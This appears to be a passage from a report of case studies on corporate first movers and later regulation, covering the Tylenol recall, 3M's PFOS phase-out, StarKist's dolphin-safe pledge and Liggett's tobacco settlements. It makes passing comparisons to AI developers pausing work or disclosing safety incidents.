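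Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 8 percent but rebounded in less than a year, according to *1982 Chicago Tylenol murders*, an encyclopedia article. The Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reported that by 1986 Tylenol again led the market for non-aspirin painkillers, after a public relations campaign that cost more than $100 million. Johnson & Johnson's shares stood at about $46 before the poisonings, then fell by $7, but closed above $47 on the day the company presented the new package. Share prices in general also rose that autumn, so investors may still have thought the company had lost some value.

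The crisis also raised the share of consumers who knew that Johnson & Johnson owned Tylenol from less than 1 percent to more than 47 percent. That association could have damaged the company's other products, but business schools came to teach the recall as a model of crisis management. Some of that admiration rests on the mistaken belief that the company recalled everything at once, but its chairman did propose a wider recall before the FDA supported one.

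The poisonings almost certainly left Johnson & Johnson worse off, but the recall itself was probably a good investment. The company could have lost the Tylenol brand if it had left the capsules on sale, and another death would have put its other products at risk too.

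## 3M's exit from PFOS and the rules that followed

3M's exit from PFOS did more to make a rule possible than the Tylenol recall did, since the Food and Drug Administration would probably have required sealed packages even without the recall. American law made it very hard for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban a chemical that companies were already using, but fairly easy to stop an abandoned one from coming back. Once 3M, the only American producer of PFOS, stopped making it, EPA could use its power to block the chemical's return.

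3M had sold products based on PFOS for about forty years. These products kept oil, water and stains off carpets, clothing and food packaging, and some went into firefighting foam. PFOS and PFOA belong to a large family of chemicals called per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), known as "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down in nature. 3M made 80 to 90 percent of the world's POSF, the ingredient from which companies make PFOS and its relatives, according to ITRC's technical guide *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*.

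### What 3M knew and what it told EPA

3M and DuPont knew as early as the 1950s that PFAS from their products were building up in people and animals, according to company documents described in Martucci's *3M settles chemical contamination claims for $7.35 billion, while admitting no guilt*. San Diego Earth Times' *The Scotchgard Papers*, a critical history, quotes an internal warning that workers might be absorbing the chemicals faster than their bodies could get rid of them. In the summer of 1997, 3M found PFOS in blood bank samples it had meant to use as a clean comparison for its workers' blood.

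3M told EPA that PFOS was in the general population's blood and paid for research into its spread and effects. In a 1998 study, pregnant rats received regular doses of about 3.2 milligrams per kilogram, and most of their offspring died within four days. EPA learned of the result soon afterwards. The head of its chemical control division summarised the evidence in an email to foreign regulators (Auer, 2000, in *Phaseout of PFOS*). He wrote that many second-generation rats died at a daily dose of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, which he called very unusual. He also estimated that people take four years to eliminate half the PFOS in their bodies.

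These doses were far above anything people were likely to receive. 3M's medical director said PFOS would have to build up for something like "hundreds of thousands of years" to be a threat. Auer admitted that EPA's risk assessment was preliminary and rested on many assumptions. But PFOS accumulated because it did not break down, so exposure was likely to rise as long as production continued.

The most favourable account of 3M's conduct is Higgins's *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS* (2003), which stresses that the company approached EPA before the law required it to. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. Higgins interviewed a 3M spokesman and an EPA official, and reports that neither the company nor the agency thought the first blood findings met that standard.

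However, 3M did not report everything on time. In June 1999 it signed an agreement with EPA to audit its own compliance with the Act. In August 2000, three months after announcing its exit, it asked EPA to refile 31 studies and other items as substantial-risk reports. The audit ended in a penalty of $1,521,481 for 244 counts, about $6,200 each, according to EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006). EPA (2006) said when it announced the settlement that several of the violations concerned reporting on PFOS and PFOA. 3M had disclosed the violations itself and neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. EPA reached its own conclusion on only ten of them. The penalty is therefore good evidence of late reporting but weaker evidence of deliberate concealment.

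Critics also point out that a 3M toxicologist resigned in protest in 1999 and alerted EPA. Martucci dates the regulators' active investigation from that resignation. EPA knew about the rat study by then. The toxicologist may have made officials take the problem more seriously, but 3M had already told them about at least part of it.

### Pressure without an order

On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, including PFOA. EPA's statement that day began "Following negotiations between EPA and 3M", yet agency head Carol Browner praised the company for "coming forward voluntarily".

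Three days later the New York Times published a less flattering account from EPA officials, who said they had pressed 3M to find a solution and would have acted to remove the product from the market if the company had not. 3M told the newspaper that it had negotiated with EPA but made its own decision, and that nobody had discussed a recall. Sloan (2000) forwarded the article to colleagues at 3M in an email titled *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version of Why*, which survives as a court exhibit.

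EPA would have struggled to carry out its threat. To ban a product already on the market, the agency had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, after considering its benefits, the available substitutes and the economic consequences. EPA had attempted a near-total ban only once, on asbestos in 1989. It spent almost ten years on that rule and assembled 45,000 pages of evidence, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down. On the day of 3M's announcement, Auer wrote that regulatory action against PFOS "would have been difficult and time consuming at best".

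Higgins goes too far when he concludes from this that the threat of EPA action was "virtually nonexistent", because the agency could hurt 3M without winning a ban. He himself thinks 3M's reputation might have suffered badly if EPA had publicly described a chemical in carpets and popcorn bags as persistent, accumulating and toxic. In its press release, 3M said the decision "anticipates increasing attention" to persistent materials.

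Calling 3M's exit "voluntary" is accurate in that no law or order required it, but the word can wrongly suggest that the company acted unprompted. In the weeks before the announcement, EPA had asked 3M what it was going to do.

### What 3M gave up

The affected products brought in about $320 million a year, or 2 percent of 3M's sales. About 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with them. The company expected a one-time charge of around $200 million, but otherwise expected to meet analysts' forecasts for the year. Its shares rose just over a dollar, to about $87, in the first days after the announcement.

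3M kept or regained some of this business. By July 2000 it was already seeking EPA approval for substitutes, and it later made related chemicals with a chain of four carbon atoms instead of eight. Giving up PFOS was a real but modest sacrifice, much like DuPont's when it gave up CFCs.

In May 2000, 3M said it would substantially end production by the end of the year. Its *Phase-out Plan for POSF-Based Products* (2000), sent to EPA in July, set a slower schedule. Customers had to place final orders by 1 October. Output would then fall to 12.3 percent of the 2000 level in 2001 and 4.5 percent in 2002, and stop in 2003. The remaining production was for uses that protected health or safety, had no acceptable substitute yet, or met a government requirement. According to ITRC, 3M completed most of the phase-out by the end of 2002 and the rest by 2008.

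The plan covered 3M's factory in Belgium as well as its American plants. EPA had no authority over production there, so the company's decision ended more PFOS production than an American manufacturing ban could have.

### Rules for a chemical nobody was making

To write a significant new use rule, EPA first decides that a use of a chemical would be new and significant. It considers the chemical's production volume and how the use would change people's exposure. Once the rule is in force, anyone who wants to begin that use must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. EPA reviews the plan and can limit or prohibit the use.

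Such a rule does not stop a use that is already under way, which is why 3M's departure mattered. While 3M was making PFOS for carpets, EPA could not call that use new. Once American production had fallen to zero, any production would be a significant change. A company that wanted to bring PFOS back had to go to EPA first, and EPA no longer had to prove that an established product was too dangerous to sell.

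EPA proposed its rule on 18 October 2000, five months after the announcement and before 3M had finished its main withdrawal. It issued the rule in two parts. EPA's *Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonates; Significant New Use Rule* (2002), published in March, covered 13 chemicals used mainly in coatings for carpet, fabric, leather and paper. It treated any manufacture or import from 1 January 2001 as a new use. A company could not avoid the rule by starting production before it became final, because EPA judged what was new from the date of the proposal. EPA believed that only 3M had ever made or imported these chemicals in the United States, and nobody who commented on the proposal objected to restricting them.

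EPA published the second part in December 2002, covering 75 more chemicals, including PFOS itself. Some businesses still depended on these chemicals, so EPA allowed a few technical uses that involved small quantities and had no alternative. Its proposal had listed semiconductor manufacturing, aviation hydraulics and photography. In 2007 EPA added 183 related chemicals, which it believed American companies had almost all abandoned. It learned during the comment period that electronics and metal-plating firms still used eight of them, and it exempted those uses too.

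3M's plan largely determined what the first two rules covered. EPA dropped two chemicals from its proposal after 3M pointed out that they were not part of the phase-out. In July 2000, the company had also suggested that a regulation might cap its total production during the last two years of the phase-out. It assumed EPA would propose a rule that summer, so it was not trying to prevent one.

This is fairly strong evidence that the exit influenced the rules. EPA's legal argument depended on the exit, and the agency's own official doubted that the alternative would work. But the exit was not the only cause. The evidence that worried 3M also worried EPA, which would otherwise have had no reason to keep PFOS off the market. The rules also required little of anyone at first, because 3M had no American competitor in PFOS. They mainly kept out foreign suppliers and any newcomer that might have wanted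 3M's old customers.

### PFOA and the companies that stayed

PFOA production, by contrast, continued after 3M left. 3M was the main manufacturer until 2002, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger* reported, but not the only one in the United States. DuPont had long bought PFOA from 3M to make Teflon. It had also looked for a replacement. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) cites a 1993 DuPont memo about a possible alternative that built up far less in the livers of male mice. DuPont nevertheless began making PFOA itself when 3M left, and other producers in the United States and abroad kept making it.

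Nobody has published a full account of how much PFOA each company made. ITRC cites an estimate of 335 to 525 tons a year up to 2002 for world production of PFOA's ammonium salt, the form used to make Teflon-type plastics. That gives the size of the market 3M left, but not how much of it DuPont took over.

Companies were still producing PFOA, so EPA could not treat its ordinary uses as new and turned first to enforcement. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, according to an EPA memorandum by Nakayama (2005). WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* states that the company had failed to report information about PFOA's risks that it had obtained between 1981 and 2004.

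A month later EPA launched the PFOA Stewardship Program, the voluntary scheme that aimed for a 95 percent cut by 2010 and elimination by 2015. The eight participants were Arkema, Asahi, BASF (which had taken over Ciba), Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, Solvay Solexis and 3M with its subsidiary Dyneon. EPA suggested measuring the cuts from 2000, so 3M could count reductions it had already made, unlike companies that cut CFCs before 1986. Most participants stopped making and importing PFOA and similar chemicals and switched to substitutes, while others left the PFAS business.

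Companies outside the programme had made no such promise, and importers could still bring in goods treated with the chemicals its members had given up. EPA proposed a rule to close this gap in January 2015. The agency took more than five years to finish it, and Congress had to order it to act, according to the National Law Review. The final rule, EPA (2020), requires 90 days' notice before anyone resumes making or importing these chemicals. It also applies to some imported articles with the chemicals in their surface coatings, which could include carpets, furniture and electronics.

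EPA said in its press release that the rule "levels the playing field for companies that have already voluntarily phased-out" the chemicals. Until then, it added, anyone could have started using them again without the agency's approval. Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, a first mover would want this protection, but it came twenty years after 3M's announcement. EPA's rule on PFOS came less than three years after it. PFOA may have seemed less urgent, since Auer wrote in 2000 that it presented a different risk, but an obvious reason for much of the delay is that other companies also produced it.

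### Production abroad and the Stockholm Convention

EPA's rules could keep PFOS out of the United States but could not stop companies from making it elsewhere. In 2000 Auer thought there might be factories in Italy, Germany, Japan and Russia. Chinese companies had been making PFAS since the 1980s.

3M expected to make 8.1 million pounds (about 3,700 tonnes) of POSF worldwide in 2000. If that was 80 to 90 percent of the world total, all other producers together made roughly 400 to 900 tonnes. To replace all of 3M's output, they would have had to make five to ten times as much as before.

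China's production of PFOS increased as American companies withdrew, but without public figures we can't say how much of 3M's output it replaced. It seems unlikely to have replaced all of it, because 3M and other chemical makers soon offered alternatives to many of 3M's customers. For PFOA, ITRC reports that higher output in China, India and Russia may have offset the American phase-out. A pause by one AI developer raises the same question of who would take over its work.

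In 2009 the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to restrict the production and use of PFOS and POSF. The treaty could cover producers outside EPA's jurisdiction. It did not ban PFOS outright, and governments could still allow it in semiconductors, metal plating, insect baits, aviation hydraulic fluids and several other products. By early 2017 China was the only country known to be making PFOS, and that year it received an international grant to help reduce production. In 2019 the parties withdrew several of the permitted uses and listed PFOA for elimination, with some exemptions. The United States has not ratified the PFOS amendment.

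3M's exit may have made the 2009 listing easier, since most former users had years to find substitutes. Canada had also prohibited most uses of PFOS in 2008, so by 2009 governments had other examples to follow.

### Good conduct or limiting the damage

Higgins believes that 3M mainly wanted to do "the right thing". The 3M spokesman, the EPA official and David Roe, a former lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, all told him so. The company also had a reputation for reducing pollution, which a long fight with EPA would have damaged. Higgins thinks liability played a minor role. People who sued would have had to show that PFOS had probably injured them, and their exposure was far below the levels that harmed rats. But he recognised that courts demand less proof than EPA needed for a ban, and that a chemical that never breaks down could expose its maker to claims for a very long time.

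On the critical reading, 3M had concealed the problem for decades and stopped making PFOS to limit what it would owe. A worker at its factory in Decatur, Alabama, sued in 2002, and neighbours of the plant sued in 2004 (Minnesota Public Radio, 2005). 3M agreed to pay $850 million to the state of Minnesota in 2018, $10.3 billion to public water systems in 2023 and up to $450 million to New Jersey in 2025. In November 2026 it agreed to pay another $7.35 billion over nine years to up to 120,000 people with injury claims, without admitting liability (FOX 9, *3M to pay $7.3 billion to settle 'forever chemical' claims*).

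These settlements total almost $19 billion, about sixty times the annual sales that 3M gave up in 2000. They also cover other PFAS, some of which 3M kept making, so they do not measure what PFOS alone cost the company. Still, they show that Higgins, writing in 2003, underestimated the legal danger. It is uncertain whether 3M's managers understood that danger better in 2000. If they did, leaving was sensible, because each further year of production would have added to the contamination and probably to the claims.

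EPA could write its rules because production had stopped, even if 3M stopped out of fear of lawsuits. The concealment matters more to how much credit the company deserves. If 3M had shared what it knew sooner, EPA could have started sooner, though the failure of the asbestos ban suggests that information alone might not have gotten PFOS off the market.

### 3M's exit from all PFAS

In December 2022 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025 and work to stop using them in its products by then. It cited "accelerating regulatory trends", according to MPR News' *3M to stop making 'forever chemicals' by end of 2025* (2022), while its chief executive maintained that PFAS "can be safely made and used". EPA had signalled that it would tighten limits on PFAS in drinking water and make polluters liable for cleaning up some PFAS. A lawyer at a Minnesota environmental group said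 that governments were forcing 3M to act. EPA had little power to compel 3M when the company made its decision in 2000, but in 2022 3M was openly responding to rules it expected.

3M was also giving up much more. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reported that PFAS products had recently brought in over $1.2 billion a year and that the exit eliminated 1,200 jobs. 3M ended production on time but still had stock to sell, and its PFAS sales were $226 million in the last quarter of 2025.

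3M has not stopped using PFAS. The campaign group ChemSec reported in *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026) that the company had removed them from almost 7,000 products but still made about 14,000 that contained them. 3M says that these PFAS come from its suppliers, and that regulations or industry standards require them for some uses.

ChemSec credits 3M with starting a trend, since the German chemical company BASF plans to leave PFAS by 2028. Regulators, however, were already working on restrictions. In February 2023, less than two months after 3M's announcement, the European Chemicals Agency published a proposal prepared by five countries to restrict PFAS as a class. That was too soon for the announcement to have prompted it.

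## StarKist's dolphin-safe pledge and the labelling law

Congress was already considering a bill on tuna labels when StarKist pledged in April 1990 to stop buying tuna from boats that net dolphins. StarKist's two main competitors matched the pledge within hours, so the law that followed in November required little more of the three companies. It mainly stopped companies from falsely using the words "dolphin safe". Unlike DuPont and 3M, which gave up products they made, StarKist changed what it bought, and much of the cost fell on the owners of American tuna boats.

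### Why boats set nets around dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna swim beneath schools of dolphins. Dolphins surface to breathe, so fishermen can find the tuna by looking for dolphins. In the late 1950s, boats called purse seiners began to surround both with a net about a mile long and 600 feet deep. The crew closes the bottom of the net and hauls in the tuna, and many of the trapped dolphins drown. The method pays well because these tuna are big and ideal for canning.

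IATP's *The Crumbling of a Fragile Alliance* estimates that the nets killed 200,000 to 300,000 dolphins a year in the 1960s. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 led to limits on how many dolphins American boats could kill, and government observers sailed with the boats. American boats killed 108,000 dolphins in 1976 but only 12,643 in 1989, well below their legal quota of 20,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tuna Fishermen Fear Decision May Be Final Blow* (1990). Foreign boats killed most of the 100,000 or more dolphins that still died each year. In 1984 Congress restricted tuna imports from countries with much worse records than the United States, but officials were slow to enforce the restrictions.

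The biologist Samuel LaBudde went undercover on a Panamanian tuna boat and filmed dolphins dying in its nets. Television stations showed the film in 1988, and environmental groups, led by Earth Island Institute in San Francisco, called for a boycott of canned tuna. Some restaurants took tuna off their menus, and Greenpeace had 30,000 volunteers a night urging people not to buy it. It is unclear whether the boycott noticeably reduced total sales, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, but canners learned that some customers cared how companies caught tuna.

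### The pledge and the power of three buyers

On 12 April 1990 the chairman of Heinz, StarKist's owner, announced that StarKist would not "purchase, process or sell any tuna caught in association with dolphins". StarKist, the world's largest tuna canner, promised dolphin-safe labels within three months. The Los Angeles Times' *Tuna Canners Pledge Policy to Protect Dolphin* reported that Bumble Bee and Van Camp, which sold Chicken of the Sea, made similar announcements hours later. All three companies cited pressure from consumers.

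A tiny company called Deep Sea labelled its tuna "dolphin safe" before StarKist did, but it bought too little to affect how boats fished. StarKist's lead over its main competitors was too short for them to take its customers by selling cheaper tuna, which is the usual risk for a first mover.

Together, the three companies sold 75 percent of the tuna eaten in the United States according to the newspaper, or 84 percent according to a congressional committee. The San Diego boats had been selling nearly all their catch to American canners, so a boat owner who kept netting dolphins would lose almost all of his customers. Foreign boats had more choice of buyers, and August Felando, president of the American Tunaboat Association, predicted that they would sell to Europe and keep netting dolphins without American observers on board.

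### Who paid

The canners expected the change to add no more than a few cents to the price of a can, and StarKist's market research suggested that customers would accept this. While both were on the market, dolphin-safe tuna sold for about $400 a ton, or roughly 20 cents a pound, more than other tuna. Yet the retail price fell from $2.35 a pound in 1980 to $2.12 in 1999, even before adjusting for inflation. It might have fallen further without the pledge.

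The pledge may instead have lowered the quality of canned tuna. Boats that avoided dolphins caught more skipjack and small yellowfin, which are less suitable for canning. Americans ate less tuna per person after 1989, which some people blamed on the quality of the fish and others on poor advertising.

*Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2001) found that the label nevertheless helped canned tuna compete with luncheon meat, canned red meat and other canned seafood. Tuna consumption could still have fallen despite this benefit, if the label only slowed the decline. But almost all canned tuna carried the label after 1990, so the study could only compare sales before and after, and some other change at the time could have had the same effect. Two earlier studies, with much shorter records of sales after the label appeared, found no significant effect.

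The canners could limit their costs because they were moving production to Asia, where they could buy cheap tuna from waters in which dolphins and tuna seldom swim together. *The Politics of ‘Dolphin-Safe’ Tuna in the United States* (Fagundes Cezar, 2017) links their acceptance of the label to this move.

The American fleet had worse choices. It had 65 purse seiners, 40 of them based in San Diego, and a large one cost $10 million. Many of the boats were too small to reach the western Pacific, where most of the fleet eventually went. Fishing with poles or long lines needed far more workers. The association claimed the canners' decision threatened more than 500 fishing jobs, according to the Holmes Report, a public relations trade magazine.

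The fleet was already shrinking, however. By Felando's figures, San Diego had 130 purse seiners in 1976, which caught 300,000 tons of tuna. In 1989 the remaining 40 caught 275,000 tons, about three times as much per boat. More productive boats and foreign competition had removed most of the vessels before StarKist acted. Some fishermen also supported the pledge. A group of 300 boats that mainly caught albacore, a different kind of tuna, welcomed the canners' refusal to buy fish caught in driftnets, which had depleted the group's fishing grounds.

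### From a warning label to a protected claim

In 1989, Representative Barbara Boxer proposed a bill that would have required tuna caught with driftnets or purse seines to carry a warning that the method was "known to kill dolphins" (Los Angeles Times, *‘Dolphin Kill’ Label Sought for Tuna Cans*). The tuna industry and the Bush administration opposed it. A House subcommittee held hearings on the bill on 3 April 1990, nine days before StarKist's pledge, and on 3 May (U.S. House of Representatives, *Marine Mammal Protection Act amendments*, 1990). The boat owners had hired a public relations firm to fight the legislation before StarKist's announcement.

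The legislation therefore did not originate with the pledge, and may have encouraged it. StarKist would have had good reason to prefer a label that helped sell its tuna to one that linked the tuna to dolphin deaths.

Congress passed the Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act in October 1990 as part of a larger fisheries law, U.S. Congress' *Fishery Conservation Amendments of 1990* (1990), which the president signed on 28 November. The Act dropped the compulsory warning. A company could say nothing about dolphins, but if it claimed that its tuna was dolphin-safe, the tuna could not come from high-seas driftnets. Tuna caught with purse seines in the eastern tropical Pacific needed further proof, unless the boat was too small to surround dolphins:

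- The captain had to certify that the crew had not set a net on dolphins at any time during the trip.
- An approved observer had to have been on board for the whole trip, and an official had to confirm this and that the crew had set no nets on dolphins.
- Every exporter, importer and processor of the tuna had to endorse both statements.

Anyone who knowingly signed a false statement faced a penalty of up to $100,000. The labelling rules took effect six months later.

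A company could still sell tuna caught by netting dolphins if it left off the dolphin-safe label. The Act did restrict some imports by requiring countries with high-seas driftnet fleets to prove that their tuna was not caught in those nets. In 1992 Congress banned the sale of tuna that was not dolphin-safe.

The pledge probably made the warning seem less necessary, since few cans would have carried it once the three big canners changed suppliers. But the U.S. Senate's hearing of 25 July 1990, *Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act* (1991), still concerned a bill to require labels that told consumers how boats had caught the tuna. The boat owners were also lobbying to base the label's wording on the existing legal limits, which they already met. Congress instead wrote into law roughly the standard that Earth Island had promoted and the canners had promised to follow.

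### Why honest companies want a legal definition

Shoppers cannot tell from a can of tuna whether the crew netted dolphins, so a company can label ordinary tuna "dolphin safe" and charge the higher price without paying the higher cost. Suppose shoppers would pay $500 a ton extra for tuna they knew was dolphin-safe, and supplying it costs an honest company $400 a ton extra. If shoppers think 30 percent of the labels are false, they will pay only $350 extra. The honest company then loses $50 on every ton, which can drive it to stop selling dolphin-safe tuna.

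Consumer groups raised this worry in 1990. If the government enforces a legal definition of "dolphin-safe", an honest company can keep its premium. For American boats, much of the enforcement system already existed, because the government was paying for observers to count dolphin deaths. Today, NOAA Fisheries also checks labelled tuna in shops and audits canners and importers.

### Mexico and the weaker definition

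Mexico's tuna boats depended on the eastern Pacific, so the American rules did more harm to them than to canners that bought tuna in Asia. In February 1991 the United States banned Mexican tuna because Mexico's fleet killed too many dolphins. Mexico complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). That September a GATT panel found that the United States could not block imports simply because it disapproved of how Mexico regulated its fishermen. The panel accepted the labelling law, which applied to both domestic and imported tuna and was meant to prevent deceptive advertising.

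Mexico still could not sell most of its tuna as dolphin-safe. In 1995 the Clinton administration agreed with Mexico and other fishing nations to seek a weaker definition in return for binding limits on dolphin deaths. The new definition would allow the label on tuna caught by surrounding dolphins, as long as an observer saw none killed or seriously injured. Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund supported the change, partly because other ways of catching tuna killed more animals of other species. Earth Island opposed it. Boxer, by then a senator, accused its sponsors of "gutting" the law that she and Joseph Biden had written, according to the Congressional Record's *Tuna-Dolphin Bill*.

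Congress passed the weaker definition in 1997, but its opponents won a condition that it would take effect only if the Commerce Department found that netting dolphins did not significantly harm their depleted populations. The department made that finding in 1999 and again in 2002, and Earth Island and its allies challenged both findings in court. Judges ruled that the department had not done the research Congress required, and in 2004 a court found plentiful circumstantial evidence that trade policy had motivated the second finding. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2007, and the strict definition survived. The major canners had promised to keep to it even if the law weakened.

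Mexico challenged the label at the WTO in 2008. In 2012 the WTO ruled that the label discriminated against Mexican tuna, because the United States demanded more proof from boats in the eastern Pacific than from boats elsewhere. The courts had made it very difficult for the American government to weaken the eastern Pacific rules, so in 2013 it tightened the rules for other oceans instead. StarKist and Bumble Bee objected that this would add paperwork without changing how anyone fished. They had followed the strict standard for more than twenty years but did not want the government to demand more proof from their own suppliers.

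In 2017 the WTO allowed Mexico to impose trade penalties worth $163.23 million a year. By then the United States had revised its rules again. In December 2018 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the new version complied, which ended Mexico's challenge.

Watson (2015), in *'Dolphin Safe' Labels On Canned Tuna Are A Fraud*, argues that the law protects a few major brands. The law did burden Mexico's fleet more than those brands, but this does not show that the brands sought it for that reason, and the industry had opposed Boxer's original bill.

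### Dolphins and other animals

Dolphin deaths fell after 1990, but the decline had begun long before. The 1991 figure in the table comes from Teisl and colleagues, and the last figure comes from a 1997 report by the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Period | Boats | Estimated dolphin deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | American | 108,000 |
| 1989 | American | 12,643 |
| Around 1990 | All | 100,000–200,000 |
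| 1991 | All | 25,000 |
| By 1997 | All | Fewer than 5,000 |

The sharp fall in dolphin deaths by 1991 coincided with the pledge, but also with the import bans and with more observers on foreign boats. From 1992, fishing nations also agreed to limit dolphin deaths. The USDA Economic Research Service concludes that nobody can isolate the label's effect.

The National Research Council's *Dolphins and the Tuna Industry* (1992) divides the problem into how often boats set nets on dolphins and how many dolphins die each time. The canners' policy gave boats a reason to set nets on dolphins less often, while better equipment and training could reduce the deaths each time they did. Boats never abandoned the practice, which still produced about 61 percent of the yellowfin that purse seiners caught in the eastern Pacific in 2018. Much of the later decline in dolphin deaths therefore probably came from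 crews getting more dolphins out of the nets alive.

Dolphins that survive the net may still suffer from the fishing. Two 2007 studies cited by Fagundes Cezar found that purse-seine fishing harmed dolphins' reproduction. The depleted populations showed little sign of recovery for years, but a 2008 government report found the first indications of one.

Boats that avoid dolphins often fish around floating objects that attract tuna. These objects also attract young tuna, sharks and other animals, which die in the nets as bycatch. An early study put the bycatch at thousands of times that from setting nets around dolphins, but a 2012 study found only two or three times as much as with other methods. A 2013 study found that non-tuna bycatch was no higher than in other commercial tuna fisheries and consisted mainly of species not under threat. Tuna can therefore meet the dolphin-safe standard even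 if the boat that caught it also killed sharks and young tuna.

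## Liggett's break with the tobacco industry and the 1998 settlement

In 1996 and 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the five leading American cigarette makers, settled lawsuits that the rest of the industry was fighting and agreed to help the states sue its competitors. Those competitors went to court to stop Liggett from keeping its promises, unlike StarKist's main competitors, which had matched StarKist's pledge within hours. In November 1998 Liggett's competitors signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which committed them to large payments and limits on marketing.

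### A company that could not afford to lose

Since the 1950s, cigarette makers had fought every claim that smoking made people ill, regardless of expense, and most plaintiffs had given up. The first jury award against the industry, $400,000 in a case that named Liggett, was overturned on appeal.

This strategy suited large, profitable companies. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) compares Liggett's parent, Brooke Group, with its competitors. In 1995 Brooke Group earned $14 million before depreciation, interest and taxes on sales of $338 million, a margin of 4 percent. Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco each had a margin of 23 percent. Brooke Group also had $407 million of long-term debt, while its shares were worth $160 million. Liggett had about 2 percent of the cigarette market, compared with 43 percent for Philip Morris.

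Bennett LeBow, who ran Brooke Group and owned 56.5 percent of it, told PBS that losing a single case to a state would have bankrupted Liggett immediately. He had let Philip Morris pay part of Liggett's legal fees, but did not want Liggett to become a "satellite" of Philip Morris.

The tobacco industry's risk of losing in court was growing. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By June 1997, 39 states had sued. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that lawsuits pending against each of the five largest tobacco companies rose about tenfold from 1994 through 1997.

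Dahiya and Yermack argue that Liggett had little reason to stay loyal to the industry. With 2 percent of the market, it received a tiny share of the benefit of the industry's silence, yet its evidence could cost the other companies billions. If settling went badly, Brooke Group's lenders would bear much of the loss. Dahiya and Yermack are puzzled that Philip Morris didn't buy Liggett years earlier to prevent it from settling.

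### The two settlements

On 13 March 1996 Brooke Group announced that it had settled the Castano case, a class action on behalf of smokers nationwide who said they were addicted to nicotine. Liggett would pay up to 5 percent of its pretax income, capped at $50 million a year, for 25 years. In May an appeals court refused to let the case proceed as a national class action, which made this settlement moot.

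Two days after the Castano announcement, Brooke Group settled with Florida, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi and West Virginia. A year later it reached a much broader agreement with 22 states, including those five.

| | March 1996, five states | March 1997, 22 states |
|---|---|---|
| Regular payments | $5 million over about ten years, plus 2.5 to 7.5 percent of Liggett's pretax income | 25 percent of Liggett's pretax income for 25 years |
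| Admissions | None | Smoking causes cancer and heart disease, nicotine is addictive, and the industry markets to minors |
| Warning on packs | No new warning | A statement that smoking is addictive |
| Evidence | No waiver of legal privilege | Internal documents, including confidential legal papers, and testimony from employees |
| Marketing | Most of the youth-marketing rules proposed by the FDA, at a cost of no more than $1 million a year | The FDA's rules on sales and marketing to minors |

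The first agreement required little of Liggett. According to Brooke Group's *Schedule 13D/A* (1996), an investor filing that includes the contract, Liggett denied any wrongdoing and could withdraw from its deal with a state if the other companies won there. LeBow told shareholders that this gave the company "the best of both worlds". Dahiya and Yermack report that he also promised to help the states investigate his competitors, but he stressed in his press release that Liggett had not waived any legal privileges.

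The 1997 agreement was a more serious break, though not because of the money. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* put Liggett's profits for the previous year at about $8 million, which would have meant a payment of $2 million. Frontline's *1996* reports a pretax loss of $14.6 million, which would have meant no payment. Interest on Liggett's debt may explain the difference. Accounts of the agreement also mention a further payment of up to $25 million but differ on when it was due. Washington's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, said the state would not recover much from Liggett but expected the agreement to "unleash billions of dollars" from others (Washington State Attorney General (1997)).

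The four larger companies obtained a temporary restraining order in North Carolina on the day of the announcement. They argued that some of Liggett's papers recorded joint discussions among the industry's lawyers, so Liggett had no right to disclose them. The agreement already provided for such a dispute. Liggett would file the contested papers with the courts hearing the tobacco cases, and each judge would decide whether the plaintiffs could use them.

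### How a defector makes its competitors settle

A company settles if the price is lower than what it expects to lose at trial, including legal fees. Suppose a state sues a cigarette maker for $10 billion, and a trial would cost each side $100 million. The company thinks it has a 5 percent chance of losing, so it will pay at most $600 million to settle. The state thinks it has a 20 percent chance of winning, so it will accept no less than $1.9 billion, and the case goes to trial.

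Now a competitor gives the state documents and witnesses, and both sides put the state's chance of winning at 30 percent. The company will pay up to $3.1 billion and the state will accept $2.9 billion, so they can settle. The evidence has raised the price of a settlement and brought the two sides closer to agreement on the likely result. A company facing similar lawsuits in dozens of states has even more to fear, because every state can use the same evidence.

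Liggett's papers could have this effect because the companies had planned their defence together. One company's disclosure, whether about cigarettes or an AI safety incident, threatens its competitors most if they behaved the same way.

State officials compared Liggett to a minor drug dealer who testifies against major traffickers. Michigan's attorney general told The New York Times (1997) that the states had persuaded "the least important culprit" to give evidence. In criminal cases, too, the first defendant to cooperate usually gets the most lenient terms, because prosecutors have less need for a second witness to the same events. Liggett was also small, so the states gave up very little by excusing it from most of what it might have owed.

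### How much Liggett contributed

The timing suggests that Liggett's defection influenced the major companies. Within two weeks of Liggett's first settlement, RJR Nabisco's chief executive, Steven Goldstone, said for the first time that he would be interested in a "resolution" of the legal and political fight over cigarettes. On 16 April 1997, less than a month after Liggett's second settlement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the major companies were negotiating. On 20 June they agreed to a proposed national settlement of $368.5 billion over 25 years.

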